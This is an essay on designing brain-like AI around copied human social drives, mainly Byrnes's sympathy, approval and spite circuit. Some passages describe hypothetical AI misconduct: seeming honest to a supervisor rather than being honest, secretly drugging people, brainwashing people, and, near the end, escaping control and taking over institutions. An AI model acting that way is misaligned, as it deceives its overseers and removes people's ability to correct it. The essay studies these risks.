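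This is a good reason to study human drives, but it leaves open how closely an AI's drives would need to resemble ours. People who have done a lot of good have usually done it within families, professions and legal systems that also restrained them. An AI with one person's motives wouldn't automatically have those restraints.

### Plans for borrowing human motives

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) starts with seven emotional systems that people share with other mammals, taken from Panksepp and Biven's list: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The proposed AI would learn what people value by watching them, with these systems as its first guess. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, so an observer also needs some assumptions. Mammalian emotions are a reasonable source of those assumptions, so the proposal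 partly solves this problem.

Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. A robot that began by assuming that mammals form bonds should need fewer examples to understand what the pet means to the family. But the robot could understand these bonds without caring about anyone, and its designers would still have to make it act on what it learned.

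In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly proposed that a brain-like AI should have social drives of its own. They suggested that drives towards social contact may be essential for developing intelligence as well as useful for making the AI friendly. If so, even a developer with no interest in safety would have a reason to include them. Jilk later called this a "devil you know" strategy in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, because people have thousands of years of experience raising children and none raising an alien mind.

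*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) recommends a narrower plan of copying the mechanism by which mammals bond. The plan would start with the receptors in the brain's reward circuit for oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding and trust. The aim is an AI with the temperament of a cheerful, good-natured dog.

Mineault and colleagues would try to infer the human reward function from data, then remove aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy from it. One method is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's activity best matches the brain's. So far this hasn't distinguished objectives well. Networks trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts as well as networks trained to predict the next word did. On a set of vision benchmarks, the match between networks and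 brains had hardly improved in six years.

Another method works backwards from dopamine. If dopamine carries the TD error, then rearranging the formula gives the reward:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Suppose an animal expects a reward of 0.75, gets some juice, and expects nothing more afterwards. If the recorded error δ is 0.25, the juice was worth 0.25 + 0.75 − 0 = 1. But researchers have to estimate what the animal expected. If it really expected 0.5, the juice was worth only 0.75. The method also fails wherever dopamine carries something other than a reward prediction error, as it does in the tail of the striatum.

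Mineault and colleagues list further complications. Rewards shrink as a need is met, so water is delightful to a thirsty person but unpleasant to someone who has drunk too much. Rewards also change with age and social setting. The shrinking could be useful for safety, because an AI rewarded this way for making paperclips would lose interest long before it had turned the world into them. But social rewards, which matter most for this plan, are among the least understood.

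### Sympathy, approval and their hostile counterparts

Byrnes has the most detailed theory of what a designer would copy. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposed a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produces both compassion and spite. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on whether you regard the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you.

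| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval: it feels good if they are pleased with you and bad if they are annoyed |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good and their happiness feels bad | Provocation: it feels good to annoy them |

Suppose Nadia sees her colleague Tom drop his lunch on the floor. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to his face and voice and signal that she is attending to a person. Her brain registers that Tom is upset. Whether this feels good or bad to her depends on whether the circuit is set to "friend" or "enemy", and the strength of the feeling depends on how much Tom matters to her, which her brain tracks through her own bodily arousal. Byrnes describes this in words, but a simplified formula would be

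reward = importance × setting × the other person's apparent feeling

where the setting is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If Tom's importance is 0.5 and his feeling is −1, Nadia gets a reward of −0.5, so she wants to do something about it. She gives him half her sandwich, his feeling rises to 0.6, and her reward rises to 0.3. Tom is now also thinking gratefully about Nadia, so some of what she enjoys is approval. If she had regarded Tom as an enemy, his accident would have given her a reward of +0.5.

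Nadia can also feel bad for Tom when he isn't there. Byrnes explains this by comparing it to the fear of spiders. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one you only know is behind the wardrobe. If you felt bad only when you saw the spider, you would learn to close your eyes. He thinks a learned predictor, like the one for flinching, extends the innate reaction to thoughts that resemble the real thing. In the same way, thinking about an absent friend's trouble can produce a real negative reward, which keeps the concern from fading.

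People also feel good or bad when they imagine how someone they admire would see them, even if nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks that pride, a moral self-image and much of the wish to follow social norms come from this.

### How much of the theory has experimental support?

The evidence is better for the kinds of cells Byrnes's circuit would need than for the circuit itself, whose groups of neurons are hypothetical. Researchers have found cells in the mouse hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and the urge for company, so it is plausible that such cells also produce compassion.

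An experiment on infants fits his idea of sympathy. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which infants' pupils shrank both when the infants helped someone and when they saw somebody else help. This suggests that they cared about the person's trouble ending rather than about getting credit for it. The evidence is indirect, because pupil size reflects attention and doesn't show which cells are responsible or whether those cells produce a reward.

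Byrnes argues for the theory mainly by pointing to how much everyday behaviour it explains. For example, people often condemn someone who helps a suffering person a little and then leaves, but don't condemn the many who never came. He suggests this is because everyone learns from childhood to look for friends who are moved by their troubles. People can judge this only when someone is face to face with suffering, so they see the person who leaves as an enemy but form no judgement of those who never came.

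This theory is ingenious, but readers have found cases that fit it less well. One commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while wanting that soldier's side to lose. People can also admire a rival. And in research from 1988, people found being outperformed at something they cared about more threatening when the other person was close to them. A single switch between friend and enemy doesn't obviously produce any of this. The switch might flip rapidly, or other drives might be involved, but each addition makes the theory harder to test.

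In a comment on *Social drives 2*, another reader asked how norms get started. Approval can keep people enforcing an existing norm, but some other motive must have made them begin. Sympathy for victims could explain rules against harm, but people also punish harmless offences such as wearing the wrong clothes. Byrnes replied that social patterns may first arise for non-social reasons and only later gain people's approval.

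Sarma and colleagues consider unreliable results in biology and psychology a key obstacle to basing AI values on research in those fields, and they began collecting studies for other scientists to repeat. An engineer who copies a brain circuit needs the finding that describes it to be correct.

### Removing spite

On Byrnes's theory, the hostile half looks easy to remove. Programmers would fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", and the AI would never enjoy anyone's suffering. He also suspects that different groups of brain cells handle friends and enemies, which would make the two halves easier to separate. Sympathy and approval, by contrast, come from the same circuit in different situations, so a designer who wanted only one would have to do more than leave out some cells.

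Byrnes thinks an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because it could care about their victims and plan ahead.

Byrnes takes another side effect more seriously. In his theory, people respond to others' emotions partly by briefly feeling something similar, so an AI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in people, or might misread them in ways that disrupt the rest of the circuit. Designers might therefore have to keep spite at a very low level, include it only during training, or find an artificial substitute, such as labelling the AI's concepts of human emotions from outside. Byrnes leans towards the substitute, but designers would first have to find those concepts and then keep the labels accurate as the AI learns, which brings back much of the difficulty of writing a goal directly.

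Sympathy also needs limits, because by itself it rewards making people feel good whether or not they agree to it. Byrnes thinks a powerful AI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. A milder version would slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks. In people, the drive for approval usually prevents this, because most of us would be ashamed to do it.

An AI would therefore need both drives in the right proportions. Byrnes reasons that very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so some setting in between should work. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows what that setting is.

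The right setting may also depend on what the AI can do. Suppose secretly drugging a town would earn an AI 10 points from sympathy, for the happiness it caused, and −5 from shame. If its designers multiply sympathy by 0.4, the plan scores 4 − 5 = −1 and the AI rejects it. Later the AI becomes able to drug a whole country, which would earn 1,000 points from sympathy before the multiplier. The plan now scores 400 minus the shame, so the same setting is safe only if the shame has grown to more than 400 points. These numbers are invented, but human shame doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the number of people affected.

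Byrnes also considers a slower failure, in which an AI respects social norms but gradually shifts them until people accept being drugged. He answers that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. That is possible, but it depends on the AI caring about current norms rather than the ones it would bring about.

### Whom the AI would count as a person

People often fail to sympathise with others. According to Byrnes, this can happen because you aren't thinking about the person, don't see them as a person, see them as an enemy, consider them unimportant, or believe they are fine. *Who Counts as Human in Your Mind?*, a 2026 podcast episode with Lasana Harris, similarly describes dehumanisation as a brain not fully using its social circuitry on someone.

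Sympathy can even cause these failures. Another person's suffering feels bad, and you can stop the feeling by helping, by looking away, or by persuading yourself that the person deserves it. Looking away is usually easier than helping. Byrnes therefore finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. He suggests that they pay attention partly because compassion looks admirable and anxiety holds their attention, and perhaps partly out of love.

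This is a problem for editing human social drives. Byrnes sees no use for love in his AI, and few designers would want to include anxiety. But if love and anxiety help stop people from ignoring suffering, an AI that has sympathy but lacks both might easily overlook it. Byrnes would probably add a reward for paying attention to people, which would help, but the AI could still watch a person closely and wrongly conclude that the person was doing well.

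Sympathy can also go to things that don't need it. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and LaMDA, a Google language model that Blake Lemoine tried to help. In Byrnes's plan, ordinary software would detect human faces and voices and signal to the AI when it was dealing with a person. He would tune the detectors to people, not animals, but expects animals to benefit anyway because most people want them treated well when that requires no sacrifice.

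Such detectors are easy to build but also to fool. Soft cloth partly satisfied the lonely mice in Liu's experiments, and a cartoon or a chatbot with a realistic face could similarly set off this AI's detectors. A person who communicated only by typing might not set them off at all. Human babies also start with crude detectors and mostly learn to tell people from toys, but they learn this with all their other drives in place and with other people correcting them.

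### Would decency survive without equals?

Most people live among others who are about as powerful as they are and can catch them cheating. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether human decency depends on this. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable AI could tell lies that nobody would ever discover, so imagining getting caught would no longer deter it. An AI that wanted admiration could also brainwash people into adoring it.

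Byrnes decided that fear of getting caught wasn't his main motive for being honest. He worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and isn't much bothered by annoying people when he is confident that he is right. He thinks he takes pride in being honest. Some people similarly care how they would look to Jesus or a fictional character, whom they can't brainwash. He cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. He concludes that decency can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the motives develop in the right way.

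One politician is weak evidence, and many rulers are counterexamples. Lee also still depended on other people, while an AI might not.

Byrnes proposes controlling where the AI's pride comes from. A man might become a proud wine expert because friends he admires are wine experts. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AI. If the AI mainly wanted the approval of a supervisor named Hugh, it would learn from experience that Hugh looked pleased whenever it succeeded, and it is easier to learn to seem honest to Hugh than to be honest.

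He would instead give the AI a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He hopes it would come to admire clear and honest thinkers and take pride in being one. It would then tell people the truth about AI risks even when they didn't want to hear it.

Byrnes believes that this is roughly how he became honest, and concedes that it may appeal to him partly because it is familiar. He is unsure how the mechanism works. He calls the plan his favourite but adds, "I hate it and expect it to fail". A love of understanding doesn't obviously lead to honesty, since a spy or a fraudster can enjoy working things out as much as a scientist.

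A co-author of the 2017 paper no longer thinks its approach is adequate, even for a fairly human-like AI. One reason is that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so the AI probably won't have them. The other is that humans aren't well aligned outside their particular social setting, which an AI wouldn't share.

Human conduct is often bad inside that setting too. The co-author argues that psychopaths help start genocides and systems of slavery, but that these also depend on many ordinary people with normal social instincts. Such people persuade themselves that the victims aren't human or started the trouble, and they go along with their neighbours because refusing would endanger their families. Removing spite from an AI would deal with only part of this. An AI wouldn't necessarily have a family to protect or neighbours to please, which might make it better than people in this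 respect. But the wish for approval that Byrnes wants to keep is also one reason people go along.

### Raising an AI

A child's values depend on upbringing as well as on drives. People from different cultures and religions grow up with different ideas of a good life. Children who spend their early years isolated in orphanages are much more likely than other people to have social difficulties as adults, even if families later adopt them. These effects can make it seem that a loving family could give an AI good values without researchers having to find the drives.

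Byrnes responds to the idea of raising an AI like a human child by noting that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that someone often ended up badly injured. The same upbringing affects animals differently if they have different drives. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a child who responds to kind parents by becoming kind has inherited machinery that produces this response. Somebody would have to build that machinery into an AI, and making an AI that becomes kind only if it has kind parents is harder than making one that is kind regardless.

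Mineault and colleagues note that domestication relies on social circuits that people and animals share, and they hope for an equivalent "AI domestication". A puppy raised in a family usually turns out well because breeding had already changed what dogs respond to.

Most serious proposals therefore combine drives with upbringing. Jilk wants to raise a human-like AI much like a child, in a caring and supportive home. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* proposes robots that acquire helpful behaviour in stages. In its simulation, what an agent learned from one kind of helping carried over to another. This suggests that the order of lessons could be useful, but a simulated agent with two helpful behaviours is far simpler than a person with a conscience.

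Giving a brain-like AI a human childhood could slow down its training. Byrnes thinks such an AI might run 1,000 times faster than a brain, so 20 years of experience would take about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of conversation with people at their normal pace, those conversations would take 30 weeks, day and night. Ten copies could cut this to three weeks by each talking to a different person and then pooling what they learned, but a company that skipped the conversations would still finish sooner.

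Byrnes suggests that the AI could learn mostly by watching videos, which it could play at high speed. People could label which characters deserve admiration, and the AI would tend to imitate those characters. One reader objected that babies seem to learn much better from interacting with people than from watching them. Videos also can't teach an AI what it is like when someone approves or disapproves of it, so Byrnes would still include some live conversation.

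An AI wouldn't have a human body. People learn what pain and hunger are by feeling them, and in Byrnes's theory, they use their own feelings to interpret other people's. Designers could simulate a body, give the AI artificial versions of these feelings, or find its concepts of human feelings and label them. Each option would make the AI less like the humans it is modelled on, and so would any mistake in copying the drives. For instance, researchers might understand the fifth of the circuitry that explains most human social behaviour but miss the rest.

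If an AI were like a person in every respect, we could predict its behaviour from how people behave. Once it differs in speed, body, upbringing or power, someone has to work out which differences matter. Byrnes says this requires a detailed theory of how drives and experience together produce moral judgement, and that nobody has written the textbook on it. The human example is therefore much less reassuring than it first seems, though it does give us a real case to study, which an invented goal doesn't.

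### Would the designer have chosen the AI's goals?

Jilk accepts that we can't know what goals such an AI would have, any more than we know what our children will want as adults. Its teachers could encourage certain goals, but it could later drop them. At best, he hopes that one of its lasting goals will be to preserve humanity, the way many people want to protect animals.

Designers would have somewhat more influence than parents. Parents can't decide whom their teenager admires, but designers could write a program that recognises chosen people in a video and makes the AI admire them. Designers could also adjust the strength of each drive and start again if they disliked the result. Byrnes now wants to study how differences in people's innate drives lead to differences in adult personality. If that worked, designers might be able to choose an AI's temperament with reasonable confidence,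 for example by making it unusually honest and free of spite.

Choosing an AI's temperament would still leave most of its goals open. Two kind and honest people can disagree about religion, abortion or whether to eat meat. Someone who wanted an AI devoted to designing solar cells would get, at best, one that might take an interest in them. Uploading a chosen person has the same limitation, but people could get to know that person before the upload, which they couldn't do with a newly built AI.

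Designers could try to fix a few values permanently, such as that torture is wrong. Byrnes argues that this would prevent the AI from improving its morals as people sometimes have, and that a rule that depends on today's concepts may stop working when those concepts change. But he also thinks nobody can predict what an AI without fixed values will want after it has learned a great deal more. He leans towards leaving the values open, as human societies do, and trusting the AI to protect what it cares about.

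An AI that cared about people might also refuse to stay under anyone's control. Jilk expects that such an AI would have to take some control over human behaviour and institutions to prevent nuclear war, and that people would no longer be in charge. Byrnes thinks an AI that cared too much about the future would try to escape and solve the world's problems by itself. Its designers couldn't fix this just by making it care less, because an AI that cared too little wouldn't concentrate on what was important.
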